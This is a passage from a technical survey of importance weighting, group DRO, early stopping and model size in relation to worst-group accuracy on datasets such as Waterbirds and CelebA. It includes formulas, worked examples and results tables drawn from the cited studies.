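Zhao and Thrampoulidis used their two-layer model mainly to study early training. The model has a freely trainable feature vector for each example and a classifier that turns the vector into class scores. These scores should match a label matrix with one column per example. Each column has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for the others, with the column's average subtracted from every entry.

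Suppose there are two majority classes with $R$ examples each and two minority classes with one example each. The model has to learn three distinctions: between the two majority classes, between majorities and minorities, and between the two minority classes. Each corresponds to a singular value of the label matrix, which measures how strongly the distinction appears across the columns. For the distinction between the two majority classes, each of the $2R$ majority examples contributes $\tfrac12$ to the square of the singular value, so the singular value is $\sqrt{R}$. The same calculation gives $\sqrt{(R+1)/2}$ for majorities against minorities and 1 for the two minority classes.

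Let $s$ measure how much the model has learned of a distinction with singular value $\sigma$. If the parameters start near zero and line up with the three distinctions, the training dynamics reduce to

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=2\lambda\,s\,(\sigma-s),$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 without weights and otherwise depends on them. At first $s$ grows exponentially at a rate of $2\lambda\sigma$, and then it levels off at $\sigma$. The time needed to learn a distinction is therefore proportional to $1/(\lambda\sigma)$. The weights affect the speed through $\lambda$, but the final value $\sigma$ is the same with or without them. Simulations from small random starting points behaved similarly.

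Without weights, the model learns to tell the majority classes apart $\sqrt{R}$ times sooner than the minority classes. Weighting each example by the inverse square root of its class frequency removes this delay. The table applies the formulas to two imbalance ratios, with the weights scaled to average 1. The unit of time is how long the unweighted model takes to tell the minority classes apart.

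| Distinction | $R=10$, unweighted | $R=10$, weighted | $R=100$, unweighted | $R=100$, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between majority classes | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Majorities against minorities | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Between minority classes | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

If training stops at time 0.5 with $R=10$, the weighted model has learned all three distinctions, but the unweighted one still confuses the minority classes. Well after time 1, the two models are the same. With weights, the last distinction takes at most 41% longer to learn than the first, however large the imbalance.

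By the same formulas, weights inversely proportional to class frequency, rather than to its square root, would overcorrect, and the model would tell the minority classes apart $\sqrt{R}$ times sooner than it would the majority classes.

### A demonstration with 220 digits

Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained a small convolutional network on four classes of handwritten digits from MNIST, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network distinguished the two majority digits from each other by step 40, majority from minority digits by step 150, and the two minority digits from each other at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70. These results are for the training images, but test accuracy on the minority digits also rose much earlier with weights.

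The order matches the theory, but the delay is longer than predicted. At $R=10$, the formulas predict that separating majorities from minorities takes about 1.3 times as long as telling the majorities apart. In the network, the ratio was almost four. The network was also trained with full inverse-frequency weights, for which the formulas predict a reversed order, and with Adam and cross-entropy, while the theory assumes gradient descent and squared loss. The experiment therefore illustrates the general idea but does not test the formulas.

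The choice of digits also affected how soon the network learned the minorities. When 0 and 1 were the minorities and 2 and 3 the majorities, the weighted network classified the minorities correctly from the start. Swapping the roles delayed minority learning, but weights sped it up in every combination that Zhao and Thrampoulidis tried.

The theory explains why weights matter early in training, but not why stopping then should be better than training longer, since the unweighted model eventually catches up. Any lasting benefit must come from how a network generalizes to new examples, which the two-layer model leaves out. Group DRO did show such a benefit on Waterbirds, where its worst-group accuracy was higher after one epoch than after 300.

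### How strong a penalty has to be

Zhai and colleagues analysed an L2 penalty that pulls the parameters $\theta$ towards their starting point $\theta^{(0)}$:

$$\sum_{i} q_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^{(0)}\|^2.$$

The earlier linear model illustrates the penalty's effect. Its training inputs are $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, with targets 1 and −1, and training starts from zero. Without a penalty, the model predicts 0 for the new input $(0,0,1)$ whatever the importance weights are. The next table shows the result of training with importance weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

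| Penalty $\mu$ | Prediction for target 1 | Prediction for target −1 | Average training loss | Prediction for the new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.96 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | −0.70 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

A weak penalty lets the model fit both examples almost perfectly, so the weights have little effect. With a stronger penalty, the model can't fit both closely, and it fits the heavily weighted example better. At $\mu=10$, the penalty is so strong that the model learns little from either example.

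Zhai and colleagues proved a general version for very wide networks with squared loss. If the penalized model's average training loss ends below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, plus a term that vanishes as the network gets wider. They conclude that a penalty must significantly worsen the training fit to change the predictions substantially.

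The linear case shows where the square root comes from. If the average loss on $n$ examples is below $\epsilon$, the list of training errors has a length of at most $\sqrt{2n\epsilon}$. The penalized and ERM solutions differ only in directions spanned by the inputs, so

$$\|\theta_{reg}-\theta_{ERM}\|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{2n\epsilon}}{s_{\min}},$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of inputs. It is small when some input is nearly a combination of the others.

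This bound becomes weak for large datasets. With the 4,795 examples of Waterbirds and an average loss of 0.0001, the numerator is 0.98. If no input is longer than 1, $s_{\min}$ cannot exceed 1, so the bound on the change in predictions is at least 0.98, almost the distance from the decision boundary at 0 to a label of 1. A low average loss therefore doesn't rule out a large effect on a few rare examples.

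The guarantee for classification with logistic loss is even weaker. The penalized network must predict the same class as the max-margin version of its linear approximation, which does not depend on the importance weights, but only for inputs far enough from the max-margin boundary. As the training loss $\epsilon$ falls, the width of the band where the two may disagree shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{-\log 2\epsilon}$. Reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrows the band by about a third, whereas the same reduction under squared loss shrinks the bound to a tenth.

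Zhai and colleagues tested the squared-loss result on the same six MNIST images. With a penalty of 0.1, the training losses of ERM, importance weighting and group DRO fell to about zero, and the three linear models ended with nearly the same parameters. With a penalty of 10, the losses stayed well above zero and the parameters differed. The test did not measure whether the weighted models classified new digits better.

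Restoring the effect can require only a small loss of training accuracy. With the strong penalty, the group DRO model of Sagawa and colleagues still classified 99.1% of the Waterbirds training images correctly, compared with 100% under the default penalty. On CelebA, training accuracy fell to 95.0%. However, a worse fit does not guarantee a benefit, since no penalty strength helped on MultiNLI.

### Choosing the stopping point

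Average validation accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training or how strong to make the penalty, because a rare group barely affects it. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) measured how much worst-group accuracy is lost by relying on it, for three methods that train without group labels. The methods were CVaR DRO; Learning from Failure, which gives extra weight to examples on which a deliberately biased model does poorly; and their own method, Just Train Twice, which trains a first model briefly and then trains a second with extra weight on the first model's mistakes. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent when they chose the settings by average or by worst-group validation accuracy.

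| Method | Waterbirds, by average | Waterbirds, by worst group | CelebA, by average | CelebA, by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three methods had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, though ERM had the advantage of being tuned for worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically selected weaker L2 penalties and longer training, which are conditions where importance weights lose their influence.

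*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) introduces a measure of this drop in accuracy, called the price of unawareness. It is the worst-group accuracy achieved with worst-group selection divided by that achieved with average selection, given a large validation set. The ratio for Just Train Twice is 1.4 on Waterbirds and 2.0 on CelebA. Researchers still tune some methods with group labels, and the comparison tables in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) mark methods that use them for tuning and early stopping.

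The labelled validation set can be fairly small. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice kept its accuracy with a tenth of the usual validation set, or 119 images, but its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 76.0% with a twentieth. That twentieth contains only about seven waterbirds on land, too few for a reliable measurement. On CelebA, a twentieth was enough, but that was still 993 images.

Two other studies found that worst-group accuracy can be too noisy to guide tuning. In small-sample experiments with other learning algorithms, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that tuning by overall loss was often more reliable. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) recommends averaging the accuracy of the three worst groups when there are many groups. In one such setting, even selecting by average accuracy gave a slightly better worst-group result than selecting by the accuracy of the single worst group.

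Some substitutes need no group labels. The simplest is worst-class accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that using it to decide when to stop gave results slightly worse on average than the best possible stopping point. The gap was 0.1 points on MIMICNotes but 5.0 on CelebA, where the rare group is a small part of its class. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) instead sorts the validation images into clusters and treats these as groups. This can work only if the clusters roughly match the groups that matter.

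Labelling even a few validation examples by group requires someone to know which attribute is misleading. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult in real applications.

### Is early stopping enough in real applications?

Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but they do not accept that it makes these methods work in real applications. The WILDS results support their view for new environments. Koh and colleagues chose the stopping point using suitably shifted validation data, so excessive training is unlikely to explain group DRO's poor results.

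But those results do not support the theory that group DRO ends up at the ERM solution. Nearly identical models would have had nearly equal scores, but group DRO scored clearly lower than ERM on iWildCam, RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA. Group DRO changed the models in ways that did not help with new cameras, experimental batches or molecules.

Early stopping can preserve the effect of the weights, but whether that effect is useful depends on the kind of distribution shift. It helped when the test data contained known groups in new proportions, as in CivilComments.

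## Why do large models fail on rare groups, and does size make it worse?

Large networks often fail on rare groups because they can rely on a spurious correlation and memorize the exceptions. Group weights discourage this in a small model, which cannot memorize the exceptions, but not in a large one trained until it fits the data. Size can therefore cancel the benefit of weighting. There is much less evidence that size makes ERM worse for rare groups, because small models trained with ERM also neglect them.

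### Larger models trained with group weights

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, weighting the training examples so that every group counted equally. They measured worst-group error, which is 100% minus worst-group accuracy.

In an experiment on CelebA, ten-layer residual networks ranged in width from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group and 25.6% of its worst test group. The wide networks fitted every training image, but their worst-group test error was over 60%. Average test error, however, fell as the networks grew.

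The Waterbirds models were logistic regressions trained on up to 10,000 random combinations of features, which a fixed, pretrained network extracted from each picture. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 combinations that misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group. Models that fitted all the training data had a worst-group test error of at least 42.4%. The large models on both datasets had their highest test error on the smallest group, which was waterbirds on land in Waterbirds and blond men in the other dataset.

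With ERM, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Weighting gave small models an advantage over ERM, but greater size removed it. A strong L2 penalty restored much of that advantage in large weighted models, although the best weighted model on CelebA was still small.

### Which solution needs less memorization?

To find out why large models relied on the spurious attribute, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 examples, each with 100 core features that depended on the label and 100 spurious features that depended on an attribute. The attribute matched the label in 90% of the examples and contradicted it in the rest. The core features were much noisier than the spurious ones. Small weighted models reached a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large ones levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious features with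 pure noise, large models did best.

By a rough count, a large model has to memorize fewer training examples if it uses the spurious features than if it uses the core features. The spurious features reveal the attribute almost perfectly, so a model that uses only them has to memorize the 300 minority examples. The core features are so noisy that even the best classifier based on them gets about 16% of the 3,000 examples wrong, so a model that uses only them would have to memorize roughly 480. If the majority and minority were equally large, using the spurious features would require memorizing 1,500 examples, more than using the core features.

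The simulations supported this reasoning. When the groups were equal in size, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small model. Increasing model size raised this error only when the minority was small enough and the spurious features were at least as informative as the core features.

### The same comparison in a linear model

Sagawa and colleagues made the argument exact for a linear classifier. Let $y$ be the label and $a$ the attribute, each either 1 or −1. An example has three kinds of features:

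- one core feature, equal to $y$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_{core}^2$
- one spurious feature, equal to $a$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_{spu}^2$
- $N$ noise features, which are random numbers unrelated to $y$ or $a$, with a total squared length of about $\sigma_{noise}^2$.

With enough noise features, a linear model can separate any training set. Weighted and unweighted training then converge to the same max-margin classifier, which uses whichever features allow the shortest parameter vector with a margin of at least 1 on every example.

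The noise features make memorization possible. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the parameters changes the model's score on that example and barely affects its scores on the others. Raising the example's margin by $c$ this way requires a coefficient of $c/\sigma_{noise}^2$ on its noise vector and adds about $c^2/\sigma_{noise}^2$ to the squared length of the parameters.

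Suppose first that the model ignores the core feature, and that the spurious feature has no noise. A parameter of 1 on the spurious feature gives every majority example a margin of 1 and every minority example a margin of −1. Each of the $n_{min}$ minority examples then needs 2 more, so the squared length is

$$\|w_{spurious}\|^2 = 1+\frac{4\,n_{min}}{\sigma_{noise}^2}.$$

Now suppose that the model ignores the spurious feature. If the core noise has a variance of 1, the core feature has the wrong sign for 16% of examples, and for many others it gives too small a margin. Whatever parameter the model puts on the core feature, it has to memorize a fixed share of all $n$ examples, in the majority as well as the minority. Sagawa and colleagues proved that

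$$\|w_{core}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma_{noise}^2}$$

for some constant $\gamma_3$. The first length grows with the size of the minority and the second with the size of the whole dataset, so the spurious solution is shorter when the minority is small enough. In this idealized case the best core-only solution costs about $0.46\,n/\sigma_{noise}^2$ if the dataset is large, and the spurious solution is shorter when the minority makes up less than about 12% of the data.

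### The theorem and its extreme condition

The max-margin classifier can use both features at once, so a full proof has to cover mixtures too. The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues has two parts:

- With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability. The conditions are a core noise variance of at least 1, very little spurious noise, a limit on $\sigma_{noise}^2$, at least 100 minority examples, and at most one minority example in 2,001.
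- With no noise features, one minority example in 2,001 and unlimited data, the group-weighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4 when the core noise variance is 1 and the spurious feature has no noise.

After weighting, the attribute agrees with the label exactly half the time, so the spurious feature doesn't help predict the label. The classifier therefore relies on the core feature alone, and its error is about 16% in every group.

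The theorem limits the relative size of the minority so tightly that the minimum of 100 minority examples implies at least 200,000 majority examples. In Waterbirds, one training picture in 20 contradicts the background correlation, which is 100 times the theorem's limit.

The harm itself does not require such an extreme imbalance. In the idealized case, with no spurious noise, a core noise variance of 1, a very large dataset and unlimited noise features, finding the max-margin classifier reduces to a small numerical problem. Its solution gives these test errors on the minority:

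| Minority share of training data | Test error on the minority |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 1% | over 99% |

The error passes two thirds when the minority share is between 10% and 5%, so the figure of one in 2,001 comes from the method of proof. At a 10% share, the error is close to the roughly 55% that large models reached in the simulations with similar noise. Real networks are less predictable. Blond men make up under 1% of CelebA, yet the wide networks classified more than a small fraction of them correctly.

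### When the core feature isn't noisy

The linear model assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledged that this may not hold. For example, a bird's shape identifies it better than the background does, but the shape may be harder for a model to learn. Two later papers replaced the assumption.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, assumed that the core features separate the classes perfectly and then flipped each training label with probability $\eta$. Let $\gamma$ be the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the true label. A model that uses the core features has to memorize only the flipped labels, a share $\eta$ of the data. A model that uses the spurious features has to memorize the majority examples with flipped labels and the minority examples with correct ones. The difference between the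 two shares is

$$\gamma\eta+(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)-\eta=(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.99$, the spurious route requires memorizing ten more examples than the core route if all labels are correct, but only five more if a quarter are flipped. Label noise therefore makes the spurious solution relatively easier to fit. Qiao and Low proved that this solution has the smaller norm when using the core features adds more to the norm than memorizing the extra examples does. In their simulation, ERM classified the minority almost perfectly when the labels were correct, and its minority error rose steadily as they flipped more labels. More training data reduced the error, as the formula suggests, because the number of extra examples grows with the size of the dataset.

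The effect on real images was less clear. Flipping 10% of the training labels on Waterbirds lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 61.4% for importance weighting and from 84.9% to 61.9% for group DRO. Qiao and Low call the first method ERM, but in this experiment it gave every group equal weight, which makes it importance weighting. The wrong labels hurt both methods about equally, and some of the damage may have been unrelated to the background. Two algorithms that resisted label noise on coloured digits had no consistent advantage on real images.

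Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, instead made the spurious feature larger in scale, so that gradient descent learns it faster. In their example, the spurious feature matched the label in 90% of the training data. Without noise features, ERM learned the spurious feature first, then switched to the core feature to fit the remaining 10%, and generalized well. When the data included noise features, ERM memorized the 10% and never switched. They proved a version of this result for any majority share above 50.1%, so the imbalance can be far milder than one in 2,001. The proof does require the spurious feature to be large relative to the noise.

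In that account, a spurious correlation makes the model fail on rare groups only when memorization removes the remaining training errors, which would otherwise have pushed the model towards the core feature.

Unlike linear models, whose features are fixed, networks learn their features during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that in one such network, the spurious feature grows exponentially fast and soon dominates the others. As the number of inputs increases, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to zero on the minority. This proof also requires an extreme imbalance, with a minority share that shrinks towards zero.

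### Removing most of the majority

Unlike reweighting, deleting examples can change the max-margin classifier. If all groups are the same size, a model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize half the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried subsampling, randomly discarding examples from the larger groups until every group was the same size as the smallest.

On CelebA, subsampling left 5,548 images, or 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group test error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best weighted network, a small one trained on all the data. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Larger networks had lower worst-group and average errors on the subsampled data, both on CelebA and on Waterbirds, where subsampling left only 224 images.

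Subsampling also raised the average error. The widest ERM network, trained on all of CelebA, misclassified 4.6% of test images on average, less than half the subsampled network's rate. Sagawa and colleagues saw a tension between using a large model and using all the data, since worst-group error was low with either one but not with both. Later studies tested subsampling more widely and compared it with other ways of balancing the data.

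### Larger models trained by ERM

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They trained BERT and several families of image networks by ERM until the models fitted all or nearly all of the training data. They varied depth and width, and started from both pretrained and randomly initialized models.

Larger models did not have a higher worst-group error in any of these settings. Larger pretrained models had a lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, for instance, the error of a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers was about 18% lower than that of one with 18 layers. Size made little difference on two CelebA tasks, or for models that started from random parameters.

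Three differences explain most of the apparent conflict:

- **Training objective.** Sagawa and colleagues found harm in models with group weights, whereas Pham and colleagues used ERM. The two papers agree where they overlap, since the 2020 experiments also found that worst-group error under ERM was poor at every size.
- **Range of sizes.** The best weighted models in 2020 were too small to fit their training data. Most of the networks in the 2021 study were standard designs that could fit it even at their smallest, so the comparison was between large models and larger ones.
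- **Pretraining.** Greater size helped only pretrained models. A larger pretrained network may already have features that describe the bird well, which would make the core route cheaper. Neither paper tested this explanation.

Large models can perform poorly on rare groups even if size does not make them worse. The ERM models of Pham and colleagues had worst-group accuracies of 39.5% on Waterbirds, 58.4% on CelebA and 67.5% on MultiNLI. These are 10 to 45 points below the 2019 results for regularized group DRO. Pham and colleagues recommended larger pretrained models only when group labels are unavailable.

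LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that the effect of size also depends on class balancing. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, balancing the classes but not the groups. With the right balancing method for each dataset, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, with gains of up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing size either had no effect or lowered worst-group accuracy, most severely on CivilComments. When they repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with balanced classes, size helped more on Waterbirds, but the trend on CelebA did not change.

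More recent results give little reason to rely on size alone. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), larger versions of ordinary classifiers did no better on Waterbirds or on tumour slides from a new hospital. On satellite images, the only gain came from going from 50 to 101 layers. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares ResNets of 18 to 101 layers on seven datasets. The larger ones tended to be slightly better overall, but not consistently better for the worst-off group.

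*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that classify an image by matching it to written descriptions. These models were not trained on the test tasks, so they could not have memorized a task's rare examples as described above. Larger models tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA (rank correlation 0.48), but size and worst-group accuracy were almost uncorrelated on UrbanCars (0.05), where both the background and a nearby object are misleading.

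Larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways, such as their training data. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones were on average 0.6 points worse on CelebA and 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars. Results varied widely, though, and the larger model did better in almost half of the UrbanCars comparisons. The amount and quality of training data predicted worst-group accuracy more reliably than size did.

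### When theory predicts that size helps

Whether size helps also depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied a regression model in which each test input shifts by a random amount independent of its original value. The model memorizes the noise in its training data using directions that barely affect predictions on ordinary test inputs, but the shift makes this noise more harmful. Adding parameters reduces the error by spreading the noise over more directions. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models also reduces the error.

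A spurious correlation is a different kind of shift because it is systematic rather than random. In the minority groups, the background of a bird picture always points to the wrong label, and extra parameters make it easier for the model to memorize those exceptions. The theorem of Hao and colleagues therefore does not contradict the one from 2020.

A rare group's error need not move in one direction as a model grows. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derived formulas for each group's error in a regression model with random features, where one group has extra features that do not vary in the other. As the model grows, the minority's error can rise to one or more peaks. These peaks occur at larger model sizes when the data have more features per example, up to the point where the model has as many parameters as there are training examples.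 Beyond the peaks, the error falls and levels off, but in some cases it stays above the majority's error however large the model becomes. This gap shrinks as the share of core features rises.

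## Are weights needed at all if the model can represent the true relationship?

There is also a statistical reason to expect little from importance weighting, independent of gradient descent and interpolation. Under covariate shift, the relation between input and label stays the same, so a model that has learned it exactly is the best one for any distribution of inputs, and weights can't improve it. Weights matter when the model can't represent the relation and must make errors on some inputs.

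Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) analyzes maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable and is the same as ERM with the log loss. It shows that, as the sample grows, uniform weights are optimal if the model family is correctly specified, meaning that some setting $\theta^*$ of its parameters gives the true probabilities $p(y|x)$, and the density ratio $p_{te}(x)/p_{tr}(x)$ is optimal if the family is misspecified, meaning that no setting does.

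The proof that the target does not move is short, and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives it for the log loss. At any single input $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y|x}[-\log p_\theta(y|x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y|x}[-\log p_{\theta^*}(y|x)]=D_{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)\ge 0.$$

The true parameters therefore have the lowest expected loss at each input, and so also the lowest average loss however the inputs are weighted. Weighted and unweighted training both estimate these parameters, but the weighted estimate usually has more random error.

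### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose $y=x^2$ plus noise, and training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test inputs have density $5x^4$, which puts two thirds of them above 0.8. The importance weight is then also $5x^4$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 5 at $x=1$. With unlimited data, least squares gives the following fits. The errors are average squared distances from the true curve.

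| Model | Weights | Fitted function | Error on training inputs | Error on test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | none | $x-0.167$ | 0.0056 | 0.0079 |
| Straight line | $5x^4$ | $1.5x-0.536$ | 0.0406 | 0.0007 |
| Quadratic | none | $x^2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic | $5x^4$ | $x^2$ | 0 | 0 |

No straight line fits the whole curve. The weighted line follows the right end of the curve, which cuts the test error by a factor of 11 but multiplies the training error by seven. The quadratic model can represent the true curve, and fitting it recovers that curve with or without weights.

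With limited data, noise adds to these errors. When the number of examples $n$ is large, noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds about $4.0\,\sigma^2/n$ to the test error of the unweighted quadratic and $6.1\,\sigma^2/n$ to that of the weighted one. The correct model therefore needs about 50% more examples to reach the same accuracy when it is weighted.

Even for the straight line, weighting helps only with enough data. It removes 0.0072 of systematic error but adds about $2.0\,\sigma^2/n$ of random error, so with a noise variance of 1 it reduces the total error only above roughly 270 examples. Shimodaira likewise found that at moderate sample sizes the best weights lie between uniform weights and the full density ratio, and proposed choosing them by estimating the expected loss.

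### The price in effective sample size

A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If every example's loss has the same variance $v$, the weighted average loss of a fixed model has variance $v\sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$, the same as a plain average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ examples. Equal weights give $n_{\text{eff}}=n$, while the weights in the curve example give about $0.36\,n$.

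The group-balancing weights $n/(Kn_g)$ add up to $n$, and their squares add up to $(n^2/K^2)\sum_g 1/n_g$, so

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K^2}{\sum_g 1/n_g}.$$

For the four Waterbirds groups, the formula gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{16}{\frac{1}{3498}+\frac{1}{184}+\frac{1}{56}+\frac{1}{1057}}\approx 652.$$

The weighted training set thus measures the balanced loss about as precisely as 652 pictures drawn from a balanced population. The 56 waterbirds on land account for almost three quarters of the denominator. Adding pictures to the other three groups could not raise the figure above 16 × 56 = 896. On CelebA, the 162,770 training images are equivalent to about 20,200 drawn from a balanced population.

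These figures are calculated on the assumption that losses vary equally in every group. They show how well a fixed model's loss can be estimated from the data, not how accurate a trained network will be.

### Does the argument extend to flexible models?

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, strengthened the case against weights. Shimodaira had compared unweighted training only with other weightings, and only in the limit of unlimited data. Ge and colleagues proved that for a broad class of correctly specified models and a large enough finite sample, no method of any kind can beat unweighted maximum likelihood by more than constant and logarithmic factors in the worst case. Its excess test loss is of order

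$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\right)}{n}.$$

The Fisher information matrix $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how precisely the training inputs determine the parameters, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much errors in the parameters matter on the test inputs. In the quadratic example, the trace is 4.0, compared with 3 without shift.

The result doesn't require a bounded density ratio, and unweighted training has its largest advantage when the ratio is unbounded. Suppose $y=\beta x$ plus noise, with training inputs from a normal distribution centred on 0 and test inputs from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The density ratio $e^{2x-2}$ is then unbounded. The trace is 5, so the shift makes the error of unweighted training five times as large. The importance weights have a mean square of $e^4$, or about 55, which reduces 10,000 examples to an effective sample size of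 about 180.

But when the model family is misspecified, Ge and colleagues found that unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong model while the weighted version converges to the best available one. Their guarantee for weighting requires a bounded density ratio, and they proved it optimal only for specially constructed cases.

Kernel methods allow a test with much richer families of functions. Kernel ridge regression minimizes squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\|f\|^2$, where the norm is large for functions that vary sharply. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, assumed that the true function belongs to the family and considered two cases:

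- If the density ratio never exceeds some number $B$, unweighted regression with a well-chosen penalty is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The user needs to know $B$ but not the weights themselves.
- If the ratio is unbounded but its mean square $V^2$ over the training inputs is finite, a weighted version that caps the largest ratios is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

For a family with $D$ dimensions, the squared error in the second case is of order $V^2D/n$. Since $n/V^2$ is approximately the effective sample size, weighting increases the error here too by reducing the effective sample size. On Waterbirds, $V^2$ for the group-balancing weights is about 7.4.

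In the bounded case, the penalty's bias on the test inputs can grow in proportion to $\lambda B$, so a larger shift generally calls for a weaker penalty. Ma and colleagues also proved that an unweighted method can be suboptimal under a shift even when the model family contains the true function. Their example is least squares restricted to the smallest ball of functions that contains the true function, a procedure that is optimal without a shift.

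### Flexible models can still be misspecified

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, studied kernel regression when the true function lies outside the model family. As data accumulate, the fitted function approaches the member of the family closest to the truth, with closeness measured according to the weights. Uniform weights lead to the best approximation for the training inputs, and the density ratio leads to the best one for the test inputs. This generalizes the straight-line example. The true function can also lie outside the family for polynomial models, models built on a fixed number of random features, and the near-linear approximation of a finite-width network.

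Their simulations, with training inputs centred on 0, test inputs centred on 1.5 and little noise, show both outcomes. When the true function was a smooth curve, a flexible Gaussian kernel did slightly better without weights, provided each version used its best penalty. When the function was almost a step, weighting helped. A Gaussian kernel can approximate a step arbitrarily closely, but closer approximations have larger norms, which the penalty discourages. A flexible model with a penalty can therefore behave like a misspecified one. When a straight line replaced the flexible model, weighting clearly helped even on the smooth curve.

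Gogolashvili and colleagues also found that weighted regression converges more slowly when the ratio is unbounded. In one moderately rich family, their error bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ when the ratio is bounded and $n^{-1/4}$ when it is not. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the bound by a factor of 4.6 in the bounded case and 3.2 in the unbounded case. Capping the weights, with a cap that rises with the sample size, brings the unbounded rate as close to $n^{-1/3}$ as desired.

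Their account suggests that larger models may need weights less because a richer model family comes closer to containing the true relationship. They cite Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), who analysed unweighted ridge regression on random features in high dimensions, with a linear true function, and found that adding parameters could make the model more robust to covariate shift. That analysis did not include importance weighting, so it does not show whether weights would have helped further.

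### Choosing how much to weight

Users rarely know whether their model is correctly specified. Besides raising the density ratio to a power between 0 and 1, they can replace its denominator with a mixture of the two densities, as Kimura and Hino describe:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{te}(x)}{(1-\lambda)\,p_{tr}(x)+\lambda\,p_{te}(x)}.$$

These weights can never exceed $1/\lambda$, so $\lambda=0.1$ caps them at 10.

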